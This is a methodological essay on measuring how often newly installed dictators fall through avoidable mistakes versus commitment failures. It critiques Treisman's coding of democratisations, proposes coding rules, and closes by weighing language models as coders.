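The word "coup" causes the most confusion. Svolik uses it for any forced removal of a leader by insiders, including Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Geddes, Wright and Frantz count only removals by the military, which would exclude Khrushchev's. Sudduth and Bell's counts show how much the definition can matter. By their categories, 270 of their 773 rulers lost power by force or against their will. Coups, whether or not they ended the regime, account for 149 of these, or 55%. Adding 19 cases in which insiders used legal means raises the share to 62%. Counting only removals that left the regime standing lowers it to 38%. A researcher who wants every failed consolidation should therefore collect all forced exits first and label them afterwards.

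A list of regime breakdowns would miss many fallen leaders. In at least 102 of the 270 cases, insiders replaced the ruler and the regime carried on.

Legal removals are easy to overlook. Goemans explains that Archigos classes an impeachment as a regular exit unless a constitutional court later rules it unlawful. Peru's president Pedro Castillo attempted a self-coup in December 2022, and Congress impeached him. By that rule his exit would be regular, though he plainly tried to escape the limits on his power and lost office against his will. The same would apply to Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea. He declared martial law in December 2024, and the Constitutional Court removed him the following April.

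Resignations are harder to classify, because a president who "retires" may have been forced out. Zhu counts leaders who resigned under pressure as ousted, whereas the Archigos category of regular exits includes voluntary retirement. A leader's fate after leaving office can help identify the doubtful cases. According to Goemans and colleagues, 131 of 1,893 leaders who left regularly had gone into exile, been imprisoned or been killed within a year, compared with 457 of 567 who left irregularly. The 131 are worth rechecking, although some will have been punished for other reasons.

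Rulers who lasted only days or weeks can vanish entirely. Archigos includes some who held power for less than a day, and 5% of its leaders lasted under three weeks. Other compilers set a minimum:

| Source | What one entry is | Shortest case included |
|---|---|---|
| Goemans and colleagues | A leader's spell in office | Less than a day |
| Svolik | An authoritarian leader's exit | One day |
| Sudduth and Bell | A non-democratic leader | One week |
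| Powell and Thyne | A coup attempt | Seven days to count as a success |
| Zhu | A self-coup | Six months to count as a success |

Yearly data are worse because they can miss a regime that begins and ends in the same calendar year. In the yearly version of the Geddes, Wright and Frantz data, a regime that began on 1 August 2000 first appears in 2001. Vilbrun Guillaume Sam became president of Haiti in March 1915, and a mob killed him that July. A list of who held power each 1 January would leave him out, even though the study is about failures like his.

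Some people who leave quickly have not failed, however, because they took office as caretakers for a few weeks and never meant to stay. Sudduth and Bell classed 93 of their 773 rulers as placeholders and excluded them from the analysis, and Svolik left out interim leaders. Excluding caretakers is reasonable if researchers identify them by what they intended at the time, because a general who planned to rule for life but fell after 20 days can look like a caretaker from the dates alone.

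Finally, the list must include the rulers who seized power and kept it. Without them, nobody can estimate the chance of removal, p, or use survivors as a comparison group. The kinds of seizure included also matter. Sudduth and Bell estimate that rulers who overthrew a whole regime were three to five times less likely to be forced out than rulers who came in irregularly while the old regime stayed in place. They argue that beating an entire regime proves a new ruler's strength to possible rivals, although the effect fades with time. A list full of palace reshuffles will therefore contain more failures than a list of revolutions and regime-changing coups, and probably failures of a different kind.

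### Who removed the ruler and why he fell

The list shows who removed each ruler and how, but not whether better strategy would have saved him. The two generals in the earlier invented example struck for different reasons, but a dataset would record both cases as coups.

Svolik's theory explains coups by the ruler's inability to make believable promises to his allies, but an insider coup can also follow a careless dismissal or a sound gamble that went wrong. His 68% is therefore not an estimate of the share of commitment failures.

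The 68% isn't an upper limit either, since a commitment problem can also bring down a ruler whom insiders did not remove. Svolik cites work by Jennifer Gandhi and Adam Przeworski arguing that dictators facing popular opposition set up institutions partly to make their concessions credible. A ruler who cannot do this may fall to a crowd that would have accepted his concessions if it could have held him to them.

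Foreign intervention can begin with conflict inside the ruling coalition. Goemans describes how Idi Amin started to purge his inner circle in Uganda in 1978. After his vice-president, Mustafa Adrisi, was hurt in a suspicious car accident, Adrisi's supporters in the army revolted. The survivors fled to Tanzania, Amin's soldiers pursued them across the border, and the war that followed ended his rule in 1979. A five-year window would exclude Amin, who had been in power for eight years, but "removed by a foreign army" would explain his fall poorly. The purge may have been a blunder, or Amin and his officers may have reached a point where neither side could safely trust the other.

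The share of cases that were commitment failures can't be determined from the 68% that were insider removals. Hypothetically, if half of Svolik's 205 insider removals and a fifth of the other 98 cases were commitment failures, they would make up 40% of the total. If the proportions were nine in ten and one half, they would make up 77%, which fits his table equally well.

To choose between them, a researcher has to read about the cases, perhaps starting with the Archigos case descriptions. Another source is a historical dictionary by the Colpus compilers, which, according to Library Journal, covers 582 coup attempts in 108 countries and discusses the reasons behind them. Those reasons need careful handling, because officers who have just overthrown a president usually prefer to talk about his mistakes rather than their own fear of losing their commands.

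## The closest existing study, Treisman's count of autocrats' mistakes

The closest research to a count of preventable falls is about how democracies begin. Daniel Treisman, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to test theories that rulers share power on purpose, for example to head off a revolution or to reward citizens for fighting a war. He suspected that many of these rulers had been trying to keep power and had failed through their own mistakes. He studied accounts of every democratisation since 1800 and found mistakes by the ruler in about three quarters of them.

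A researcher could apply most of Treisman's method to failed consolidations with few changes. His three-quarters figure is much harder to carry over, because it measures something different from the preventable share.

### How he built the case histories

Treisman began with 316 episodes that counted as democratisation under at least one of eight definitions. Some definitions require a large move towards democracy on a rating scale. Others require a country to cross a threshold, such as holding competitive elections in which at least half of all men can vote, and the rest require both. He used all eight so that his results would not depend on picking one. The eight lists range from 51 to 183 episodes.

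Treisman then dropped 46 episodes, about one in seven, because he could find no democratic reform behind the change in the data. Chile qualified for 1909, for instance, only because enough men had learned to read and so met the literacy requirement for voting. A list of failed consolidations compiled from datasets may need to be checked against the history and cut in the same way.

For each of the remaining 270 episodes, he wrote a synopsis of the events and of how historians had interpreted them. The synopses fill more than 2,300 pages and draw on over 2,000 sources, including newspapers, diplomatic cables, diaries and memoirs. He graded the material for each case from A (a lot of information and no serious disagreement) to D (very little information). Between 66% and 77% of cases received an A or a B, depending on the definition of democratisation.

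He also rated how well the evidence fitted each of five theories of deliberate reform and each of ten types of mistake. The scale runs from 1, "very probably no", through 3, "maybe/unclear", to 5, "very probably yes". The main results count only mistakes that score 4 or 5. The percentages below are averages over the eight definitions. They total well over 100% because many rulers made several mistakes.

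| Type of mistake | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alienating the army or security services | 26% | Serbia's King Aleksandar Obrenović, whose marriage so offended young officers that they murdered him in 1903 |
| Mishandling an election or referendum | 22% | Augusto Pinochet of Chile, who expected to win the plebiscite that he lost |
| Repression that strengthens the opposition | 22% | The shooting of several students and a professor in Bangladesh in 1990 |
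| Major failure of domestic policy | 18% | Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti, who televised his wife's lavish ball to a hungry country |
| Major failure of foreign policy | 17% | Leopoldo Galtieri of Argentina, who invaded the Falklands and assumed Britain would not fight |
| Alienating civilian allies | 15% | Juan Perón's quarrel with the Church in Argentina in 1955 |
| Refusing concessions that would have calmed or split the opposition | 13% | Louis-Philippe of France, who refused a small extension of the vote in 1848 |
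| Failing to repress or watch opponents | 12% | Leaders who went on holiday as unrest spread |
| Concessions that strengthen the opposition | 10% | General Abboud of Sudan, who allowed student debates and was out of power within weeks |
| Handing power to a secret democrat or a weak defender of the regime | 8% | Francisco Franco's choice of Juan Carlos as his successor in Spain |

Treisman's (2020) *Online Appendix to "Democracy by mistake"* tells coders who rate a mistake 4 or 5 to write down the better course the ruler could have taken. This is the part of the method most worth copying, because it stops coders from calling something a blunder merely because it ended badly. The coder then notes whether the ruler's colleagues shared in the mistake, whether it came within three years of the start of the regime change, and whether the better course would have required a different earlier history.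 Treisman threw out about 7% of the supposed mistakes for this last reason.

Finally, he sorted the episodes into three paths. He classed an episode as democratisation by mistake if it included at least one mistake rated 4 or 5. He classed the rest as deliberate if the leader was still in place when the reforms were announced, and as "unintended but unavoidable" if the leader had already been removed.

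### Greece in 1974

Treisman illustrates his coding with the fall of the Greek military regime. Colonels had seized power in 1967. In November 1973 their leader, Giorgios Papadopoulos, sent tanks against students at the Athens Polytechnic, and at least 34 people died. Hardliners under Brigadier Dimitrios Ioannidis then overthrew Papadopoulos, fearing he would liberalise. In July 1974 Ioannidis backed a coup in Cyprus, apparently hoping to unite the island with Greece, and Turkey invaded. Ioannidis ordered the armed forces to attack Turkey on all fronts. The service chiefs thought a war was impossible, so they refused, forced him out and brought back a civilian politician, Konstantinos Karamanlis, as prime minister.

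Two mistakes, provoking Turkey and giving the order that turned the generals against Ioannidis, score 5. Using tanks at the Polytechnic scores only 3. It made the regime hated, but its immediate effect was to replace Papadopoulos with someone harsher.

The evidence for the two clear mistakes is unusually good. Ioannidis told an American diplomat, perhaps not sincerely, that his hasty decision might have been stupid. He also had a real alternative. The day before the invasion, an American envoy asked him what the Greeks would do to restart talks with Turkey, and Ioannidis left the meeting after 15 minutes.

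Ioannidis is also one of the few rulers in the study who clearly fits the definition of a failed consolidation, since he took power by force and lost it in less than a year. But his case shows how easily the ruler and the regime are confused. Treisman says in his summary of the case that a plan agreed with the commanders would have improved the odds for the regime, "if not, his position in it", but in the coding table he says that Ioannidis himself would have had better odds.

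### The results and how well they hold up

Averaged over the eight definitions, Treisman found:

| Path to democracy | Average | Range across definitions |
|---|---|---|
| At least one probable mistake | 74% | 67–85% |
| Deliberate | 23% | 14–31% |
| Unintended but unavoidable | 3% | 1–6% |

The ruler or his colleagues made two or more mistakes in half of the episodes and at least four in a tenth. In the 2017 working paper, Treisman had estimated that about two thirds of episodes involved mistakes, and linked the mistakes to overconfidence and the illusion of control.

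He then varied the rules to see whether the 74% would change. The last two rows of the next table are averages of the eight figures that the online appendix gives for a stricter and a looser standard of evidence.

| Version of the count | Episodes with at least one mistake |
|---|---|
| Main result | 74% |
| Only cases with good sources (A or B) | 81% |
| Only democratisations that lasted | 77% |
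| Only mistakes within three years of the regime change | 71% |
| Only mistakes in which the leader took part | 71% |
| Only reforms that stopped short of democracy | 62% |
| Only mistakes rated "very probably" | 54% |
| Mistakes rated "maybe" also count | 77% |

Most of these changes make little difference. The standard of evidence matters most, since requiring "very probably" removes about a quarter of the episodes with mistakes. Loosening it to "maybe" adds only three percentage points, so Treisman suspected a mistake without finding a probable one in very few episodes.

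If about 70% of the cases have good sources and 81% of those contain a mistake, the rate among the poorly documented cases must be between 50% and 60%. Thin records may hide real mistakes, or any ruler may seem to make mistakes once historians know enough about what he did each day. The share of cases with mistakes also rises over time, from 59% in the period up to 1926 to 79% since 1963, and better records may explain part of that too.

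### A second reader for 14 cases

One person made all these judgements, so Treisman asked a research assistant to code 14 randomly chosen cases, about 5% of the total. The assistant used the same sources and instructions but did not see his synopses or results.

The two readers agreed on the overall verdict in 12 of the 14 cases, or 0.86. Two people who were only guessing would also agree some of the time, so Treisman corrects for chance with a measure called the Brennan-Prediger coefficient. It assumes that a guesser picks "yes", "maybe" and "no" equally often, which means that two guessers would agree a third of the time. The corrected figure is the agreement beyond that third, divided by the most there could have been:

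(0.86 − 1/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 0.79

That is high. Agreement on the particular types of mistake was patchier:

| Judgement | Treisman's "yes" | Second reader's "yes" | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratisation by mistake | 86% | 86% | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Alienating the army or security services | 29% | 29% | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Refusing useful concessions | 21% | 21% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
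| Major failure of domestic policy | 14% | 50% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Alienating civilian elites | 21% | 43% | 0.50 | 0.25 |

For "avoidably alienating civilian elites", the readers agreed in only half of the cases. Corrected for chance, their agreement is (0.50 − 1/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 0.25, which is poor on one common scale and fair on two others. The second reader also found major domestic policy failures in seven cases, while Treisman found them in two.

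Treisman finds this reassuring, because the second reader usually saw more mistakes than he did, so his own coding looks cautious. But the number of mistakes depends heavily on the reader. Over all ten types, he found 22 mistakes in the 14 cases and his assistant found 35. Both found at least one mistake in 12 cases, so a large disagreement about how often rulers blunder barely affects the overall result.

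The correction for chance is also generous here. Someone who marked all 14 cases "mistake" without reading them would have matched Treisman 12 times, as often as the assistant did. Cohen's kappa, a better-known measure, accounts for this by using how often each reader gives each answer. If we treat the verdict as yes or no, two readers who each say "mistake" 12 times out of 14 would agree by chance about 76% of the time. Kappa is then (0.857 − 0.755)/(1 − 0.755), or about 0.42.

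Treisman avoids kappa because it has a recognised flaw and can come out low even when agreement is high, if nearly all the answers are the same. But each reader found only two episodes without a mistake, which is far too few for any formula to show whether two people can reliably tell an avoidable fall from an unavoidable one. A study of failed consolidations would need many more doubtful cases, and readers who choose their own sources.

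### What the 74% measures

The 74% is not the share of regimes that better strategy would have saved, even among those in the study.

Treisman counts an episode as involving a mistake if a single choice was even slightly worse than an available alternative. He acknowledges that early concessions might not have saved the regime of either Louis-Philippe or Mali's Moussa Traoré, who both refused to compromise, but says they would have improved the odds.

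In a later essay for the magazine Asterisk, he writes that choosing an action with a 10% chance of saving the regime over one with a 20% chance is generally a mistake. Ruler A in the earlier table is in this position, and his fall was only 11% preventable. If every mistake in the study were of this size, the preventable share would be 74% of 11%, or about 8%. If the best course had carried no risk for every ruler who made a mistake, the share would be 74%. The published coding isn't enough to place the true share between these figures, because nobody rated how much each mistake mattered. An average of 8% is probably too low, because many rulers made several mistakes, and correcting all of them would have helped more than correcting one.

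Looking for any of ten mistakes also makes it easy to find one. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader wrongly sees each type of mistake in one episode out of ten, independently of the others. Then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of the episodes with no real mistake would still be counted as containing one. Treisman answers a worry like this by noting that about two thirds of the rulers who made one mistake made at least two, so most of the verdicts would stand even if a critic struck out one mistake per ruler. This is a good defence against scattered errors, but a weaker one against a reader who is too ready to see mistakes everywhere, since that reader will find two or three in the same episode.

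Treisman's treatment of coups causes the most trouble for anyone interested in commitment failures. The coding instructions in his appendix list, as an example of failing to repress or watch opponents, the security services' failure to "identify and foil" a coup plot, unless they did all that anyone could reasonably expect. Every successful coup fits this example unless the exception applies. The instructions also list changing the rules for promoting officers in a way that makes a revolt more likely, as an example of alienating the army.

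In the earlier invented example, no feasible offer would have satisfied the general. A coder following these instructions could still record that the ruler had failed to detect the plot and had alienated the army, and the episode would count as democratisation by mistake if a democracy followed. The coder might be right if the ruler could have found out about the plot and arrested the general in time, but records of secret plots seldom show what the ruler's spies could realistically have discovered.

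None of the three paths covers a fall caused by promises nobody could enforce. Such a fall has to be counted either as unintended but unavoidable, a category that makes up 3% of episodes, or as a mistake. Failed consolidations are involuntary by definition, so the deliberate episodes should be left out of the comparison. Mistakes then account for 74 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 96%. A rule that classes 96% of involuntary falls as mistakes could not show whether commitment problems are rare, or are common and rulers also blunder.

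Treisman's own example of an unavoidable fall is shaky. In the Asterisk essay, he says protests and strikes during the Great Depression forced out Ecuador's president, Juan de Dios Martínez Mera, and that it is hard to think of anything that would have saved such leaders. He later writes that Martínez fell because he tried to assume dictatorial powers, which sounds avoidable. Treisman may have meant Martínez's successor, whom the army removed after he declared himself a dictator.

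Coders also can't always apply the definition of a mistake as written. It excludes sound gambles that fail, and the coding table for Greece does include the question of whether Ioannidis might have acted optimally given his uncertainty. But for most rulers, nobody can reconstruct what they stood to gain from a gamble, so coders have to judge whether another choice would have improved the odds of survival. They would probably count the offer of 30 in the earlier example as a mistake by the ruler who made it to his general.

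Finally, Treisman's sample is the wrong one for estimating how many failed consolidations were preventable. He studied only regimes that gave way to democracy or something closer to it. He left out regimes that survived, which a later section discusses, and regimes that fell to another dictator, which is how many new rulers fall. Most of the rulers in the table of mistakes had held power for a long time, or belonged to regimes that had. An ageing dictator who believes his own publicity may make quite different mistakes from an officer in his first year in power.

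Treisman suspects that mistakes may be most common at the beginning and end of a leader's tenure. New leaders should make more mistakes because they lack experience and because the incompetent ones have not yet lost power. Hubris and the habit of hearing only good news then grow with time in office. If he is right about the beginning, the share of new rulers who make at least one mistake could be higher than 74%, but we still would not know how many of them a better choice would have saved.

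### Objections and what Treisman has said since

Treisman describes the study as exploratory and makes no general causal claims. He adds that studying only democratisations reveals little about why leaders make mistakes. He also says that a mistake at first brings down only the regime, and that whether a democracy follows depends on other conditions, such as economic development. In the Asterisk essay he says that in poorer countries a dictator's mistakes are more likely to produce another dictator.

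Treisman also discusses the biases of his sources. He points out that rulers dislike admitting errors, so their memoirs should make mistakes look rarer than they were, while the people who overthrew them have the opposite incentive. He tried to discount each source for its likely bias, but it is hard to check how well he did this without going back to the sources case by case.

The journal's page for Treisman's article has no comments, and most of the information about its reception comes from his own account in Asterisk. Opponents of the governments in Russia and Belarus liked the idea that a regime could crumble after a blunder, and a pro-Kremlin talk show spent an evening attacking it. Treisman sensed some resistance among Western political scientists and reports two objections.

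One objection is that irrationality explains too much, because a scholar can call any puzzling action a mistake. Treisman replies that showing a mistake is harder than showing a rational choice, because the researcher has to work out what the rational choice would have been and then find evidence of what the ruler was thinking. This standard is convincing for a single case, and the Greek example meets it. It is less clear that anyone could meet it 270 times, and Treisman marked some of his answers as low confidence.

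The other objection is that nobody can observe the path a ruler did not take. Treisman answers that some alternatives need very little rewriting of history. When Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu held a rally in 1989, state television broadcast it live, and the whole country watched the crowd boo him. He could easily have waited until afterwards to approve the broadcast. The example shows convincingly that the mistake was avoidable, but not that Ceaușescu would have stayed in power through the winter without it, while communist governments were falling all over Eastern Europe. Estimating the preventable share requires knowing whether a ruler would have survived without the mistake, which is harder to establish than whether he could have avoided it.

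Treisman has since become more cautious about spotting mistakes as they happen. In *Trump's Push for Executive Aggrandizement Puts Democratic Resilience to the Test*, an interview for the European Center for Populism Studies, Selcuk Gultasli asked him which errors by American elites best explained the weakness of democratic safeguards. He declined to pick one, saying that mistakes are "universal and ubiquitous", that most of them do not bring down a regime, and that they are much easier to identify in retrospect. If so, an adviser at the time may also have missed some of the errors he coded.

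Treisman has put his list of cases and all the synopses on his website. Another researcher could use them to pick out the rulers in the 270 episodes who had recently seized power, and rate how much each mistake had raised the risk of removal, without repeating years of reading.

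## Writing coding rules that separate mistakes from commitment failures

Treisman's rules push coders to label nearly every involuntary fall a "mistake", even when nobody could have trusted the ruler. A study of new rulers needs a separate code for commitment failures, and coders should use it only when they have positive evidence of one. Otherwise they will use it for every fall in which they found no mistake.

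Coders can place each failed consolidation under one of five codes:

| Code | Meaning | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | A better feasible course would have clearly lowered the chance of removal | The plotters had asked for something the ruler could safely have given, or an ally had proposed the better course | The better course was impossible or more dangerous, or the plot could no longer be stopped when he made the choice |
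| Commitment failure | The plotters expected to lose their means of resisting the ruler, and he had no believable way to reassure them | They turned down offers because they doubted he would keep them, and his conduct shows that they had reason to | He refused a guarantee that they would have trusted and that he could have lived with |
| Both | A commitment problem endangered him whatever he did, and an avoidable choice made his fall clearly more likely | Officers already feared dismissal, but key units joined the plot only after an avoidable act | The fall was just as likely without that act, or the officers had nothing to fear |
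| Shock or luck | An outside event decided it, or a sound gamble failed | The event has a date, or records show that the odds favoured the gamble | The plot was already about to succeed, or he could cheaply have prepared |
| Cannot tell | The evidence is thin or fits two codes equally well | Coders can say which missing document would settle the matter | One reliable document already settles it |

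Coders who choose "mistake" or "both" should write down the better course, as Treisman's coders did. They should also estimate the chance of removal with and without that course, even if only as rough ranges, which Treisman's coding does not include.

### Who removed the ruler and what they feared

A coder needs the names of the people who removed the ruler, because motives belong to particular people. These include commanders who could have stopped the coup but stayed in their barracks. Coders also need a written rule for who counts as a plotter. Goldring and Matthews counted Hardan al-Tikriti as a key plotter in Iraq's 1968 coup because he led the capture of the prime minister. They did not count Saddam Hussein, who took part but commanded no significant forces.

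The coder then asks what these people stood to lose if the ruler stayed. Officers who helped him seize power often have the most to fear. Goldring and Matthews studied 289 members of 32 ruling bodies that came to power through coups between 1948 and 2000. The new rulers purged 14 of the 82 soldiers and security chiefs who had been key plotters (17%), but only 4 of the 114 who had not (3.5%). The 17% probably understates the danger, because a ruler could not purge officers who overthrew him first. Even so, the rulers did not purge most key plotters, so the coder can't assume that an officer who feared a purge would have faced one.

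The ruler's treatment of other allies is better evidence. In Iraq, Hussein convinced President al-Bakr that al-Tikriti was planning a coup, and al-Bakr removed him. Al-Tikriti went into exile, and an assassin killed him in Kuwait a year later. Al-Bakr then sent the other leading officer in the plot, Salih Ammash, abroad as an ambassador. Anyone watching would have had good reason to doubt al-Bakr's promises. Draft orders and new appointments to the units around the capital are also useful, if they date from before the coup.

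Plotters sometimes act on a false belief, such as a rumour that their names are on an arrest list. The failure counts as a mistake only if the ruler could have shown them the truth. A denial would not show this, since he would deny the list whether or not it existed. Leaving a frightened general in command of the palace garrison would be stronger evidence, because a ruler who planned to arrest him would be unlikely to take that risk. If any such proof would have been too dangerous for the ruler, his fall is a commitment failure even though the plotters misjudged his intentions.

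### Whether anything could have reassured them

Coders should list the promises, institutions and ways of dividing control of the armed forces that the ruler could have offered, and judge whether the plotters would have trusted each one. Research on power-sharing suggests they would most likely have trusted a party older than the regime and a council whose members command their own troops.

In Chile, a council of this kind failed to hold the ruler to his bargain. After the 1973 coup, the heads of the armed forces formed a junta in which each had one vote, decisions had to be unanimous and the chair was to rotate. Augusto Pinochet, the army chief and first chairman, made the others give up rotation and accept majority rule. When Gustavo Leigh, the air force chief, began to plot against this and refused Pinochet's demand that he resign, Pinochet expelled him from both the junta and the air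 force. If Leigh had overthrown Pinochet, the records would have supported coding the case as a commitment failure, because the ruler broke a written power-sharing agreement and his partners could not make him keep it. But a coder would also have had to ask whether Pinochet could safely have kept the agreement, because if he could, breaking it was a mistake.

A ruler's failure to set up a party or parliament isn't necessarily a mistake. In *Dictators beware!*, Sudduth argues that nominally democratic institutions reduce coup risk less than earlier studies claimed, and notes that more than 62% of coups between 1946 and 2010 changed the regime.

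A safe retirement might also reassure a rival. In *Threats and Political Instability in Authoritarian Regimes*, Shih, Zhang and Liu model a dictator and a powerful lieutenant who can each remove the other. If the loser can count on decent treatment, both have less reason to fight. They suggest that China's political stability after the 1980s may be partly due to Deng Xiaoping's generous retirement benefits, which even some purged officials received. Coders can check how a ruler's dismissed colleagues were living when the plot began. In Iraq, al-Tikriti's murder would have made a comfortable exile hard to believe in.

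### Shocks and sound gambles

An outside event counts as decisive only if coders can name it, date it and explain why even the best strategy would not have saved the ruler. Otherwise they could code almost any fall as "shock or luck", since most countries have some economic trouble in any five-year period.

Gambles are harder to code. A coder who knows only that a coup followed will think the offer of 30 in the earlier invented example was foolishly low, although it was the best choice. To code a failure as "luck", coders need evidence of what the odds were at the time, such as intelligence reports on the general or his reaction to earlier offers. If nobody can reconstruct the odds, the right code is "cannot tell".

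### When a ruler "alienated the army"

Historians often say that a fallen ruler had "alienated the army". He may have offended his officers for no good reason, or he may have angered them because he had to weaken a dangerous general. Treisman's instructions to coders excuse a ruler who failed to pay his troops if finding the money would have created greater dangers, but they make no similar exception for one who changed the promotion rules because leaving them alone would have been riskier. The category covers only "avoidably" alienating the army, but a coder working from the examples could easily forget that word, so each example should state its own exception.

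Sudduth's rules for classifying dismissals help coders infer a ruler's motive. She counts a dismissal as an attempt to weaken rivals if the officer was popular with other elites, opposed the ruler's policies or was suspected of plotting. She excludes dismissals for incompetence and checks that an account doesn't rest only on government statements. A ruler who dismissed a popular commander was probably trying to reduce a danger, though he may still have chosen a bad way to do it. A mistake is more likely if he dismissed a harmless commander to make room for a cousin.

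Coders also need a rule for what counts as a purge. Baturo and Olar warn that researchers can lump purges together with reshuffles, and that it isn't always clear whether a new post is a reward or a punishment. Babrak Karmal, the second-in-command in Afghanistan, lost his seat on the Politburo and became ambassador in Prague. Goldring and Matthews call him "all but purged", but their rule excludes him because he stayed on the party's Central Committee.

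The two explanations of an alienated army predict different evidence:

| | He blundered | He paid the price of weakening a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The plot starts after the offence, and the plotters have no deadline | The plot starts when officers expect to lose their commands, and they strike before they do |
| Plotters' statements | They complain about pay, honour or policy and make demands he could have met | They talk about dismissal or arrest and dismiss his offers as worthless |
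| Conduct of other officers | Officers whose jobs were safe join in | Officers whose jobs were safe mostly stay out |

The timing of a coup is most informative when the offence left the officers as strong as before. King Aleksandar's marriage offended Serbian officers but took no troops away from them, so it gave them no reason to hurry. A dismissal can both anger officers and threaten their power, which makes a quick coup hard to interpret. After Sharif dismissed Musharraf in Pakistan, the army took the main state buildings and arrested Sharif and the new army chief within 17 hours. Musharraf's supporters may have been furious, or they may have known that they had to act before the new chief gained control. The start date of the plot is more useful, because if they were already planning a coup, the dismissal cannot have given them the idea, although it may have determined when they acted.

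Researchers can also study timing across many rulers. *Purging Militaries* introduces a dataset with the dates of 1,007 military purges under 566 leaders between 1965 and 2005. Comparing these dates with those of coups would show how often coups follow soon after a purge and how often they occur without one.

Sudduth's data suggest that for about three years after taking power, dictators who came in by coup were less likely than others to fall to a new one. But Goemans's estimates for the first year point the other way, perhaps partly because they cover more than coups. Until someone resolves the difference, coders shouldn't assume that an early purge was safe.

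What plotters wrote or said in private before the coup is better evidence than their proclamations afterwards. An officer who admits he feared for his own command is more believable than one who talks about the nation's honour, because the admission makes him look selfish. The offers that plotters rejected are also useful evidence, especially if someone recorded why they refused.

The conduct of other officers can show how widely the ruler had alienated the army. A few months after Gaafar Nimeiry seized power in Sudan in 1969, he dismissed three members of the group that had put him there. One of them, Major el Atta, later attempted a coup, but it failed because other officers refused to join and loyal forces fought back. Nimeiry had alienated the men he dismissed but not the army as a whole.

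Historians also criticise rulers for the opposite error, letting a general grow too strong. Shih and colleagues list this among the choices that other scholars think make coups more likely. In their model, however, the ruler often has no alternative. He needs a capable lieutenant to deal with threats such as a foreign enemy, and the lieutenant gains followers and influence with each crisis he resolves. Coders should therefore ask whether anyone else could have done the general's job. They should also ask whether they would have blamed the ruler if he had made the opposite choice and still fallen. If so, the case may be a commitment problem.

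### Hiding the ending from coders

Coders who know that a ruler fell tend to find reasons for it, so they should judge his choices before they learn what happened. A researcher who does none of the coding can prepare a file on each ruler from cables, newspapers and diaries written before a cut-off date. Some files should describe rulers who survived. The cut-off shouldn't always fall on the eve of a coup, or coders will guess the ending from where the file stops. Coders then use the file to record the dangers the ruler faced, his options and what the benchmark adviser would have recommended.

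Much of the evidence about plotters' motives appears only later, in trials and memoirs. That evidence should go into a second file, which coders open after submitting their first answers. They then choose one of the five codes and note any earlier answer they would change.

Removing names from the files helps keep coders from recognising obscure rulers. But anyone who has read about Pakistan will recognise a prime minister who dismisses his army chief while the chief is abroad. Coders should report which cases they recognised, so that the researcher can check whether their answers differ on those cases.

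At least two people should code every case separately from the same files. The researcher should report agreement for each of the five codes, since overall agreement can be high even when agreement on particular judgements is poor, as it was in Treisman's check.

The coders should first test the rules on a few cases that the final study will not use. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), all doctoral students, separately classified 100 texts by whether they discussed an adversary's domestic politics. Their agreement was about 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then added clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, classified the same texts again and reached 0.64. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the texts twice rather than from the clearer rules.

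After the pilot round, the researcher should publish the rules and stop changing them. Otherwise, they could easily adjust a definition until the results look right. *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, a study of whom dictators remove from the elite, is a good model for documentation. Its appendix gives the complete source list for one case and a sample coding sheet.

Some cases will remain unclear however good the rules are. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range by counting all the ambiguous cases first as "no" and then as "yes". Suppose coders class 100 falls as 40 mistakes, 20 commitment failures, 15 "both", 10 "shock or luck" and 15 "cannot tell". Between 55% and 70% of the falls then involved a mistake. By the payoff standard, the preventable share is at most 70%, and like Treisman's 74%, this figure is probably far above the true share.

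### Language models as coders

Reading files on several hundred rulers would take a team of people years, so researchers may want language models to do some of the work. Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 models and three students the same instructions on tasks from 14 political science studies. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average agreement was 0.61, and every model except the oldest agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, the students' agreement fell to 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44. The models disagreed with one another mainly over the texts that had divided the students, so a researcher could use disagreement among models to decide which cases need another human reader.

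Other evidence is more mixed. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Törnberg in which GPT-4 classified political Twitter messages more accurately than experts, but also comparisons over a wider range of tasks in which people sometimes did better. Most of this research concerns simple questions about short texts. Deciding whether a general would have believed a promise is harder, because it means weighing a file of evidence about something that never happened. Agreement between coders also doesn't prove that they are right.

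Irrelevant features of the instructions can also change a model's answers. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on classifying what one political actor had done to another. Detailed rules raised the average score from 0.457 to 0.633, where 1 is perfect. But when the researchers listed the same categories in reverse order, 21% of the answers changed. Today's best models are far more capable, but researchers should still test any model by listing the five codes in several orders.

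It is much harder to hide the ending from a model, because its training data probably included it. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting competitions and told them to use only information from before 2023. The instruction removed only 48% of the models' advantage on events covered by their training data over later ones, and only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Harder questions don't fully explain this advantage, because on the same questions from late 2024, a model whose training data covered the period had an average error of 0.136, against 0.204 for one whose data stopped earlier.

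Checking a model's written reasoning for later facts doesn't solve the problem. Nearly 99% of the written reasoning from models trained to reason at length contained no later facts, yet these models kept a larger advantage on events covered by their training data (0.097) than the other models did (0.067). A model whose training data covers a ruler's fall could similarly rate his choices more harshly without mentioning the coup.

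*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) attributes such failures to models' inability to tell reliably which of their knowledge predates the limit. It proposes a program that checks each claim and allows only verified ones into the answer. For rulers, the program could require a dated passage from the file to support every claim. That would keep out later facts, but the model might still pick the passages that fit the outcome it already knows.

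Another option is to remove names from the files. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) describes how Glasserman and Lin used anonymised headlines to separate a model's hindsight from its knowledge of the companies involved. A researcher could ask the model to identify the ruler in each anonymised file and discard its blind coding of any file where it succeeds.

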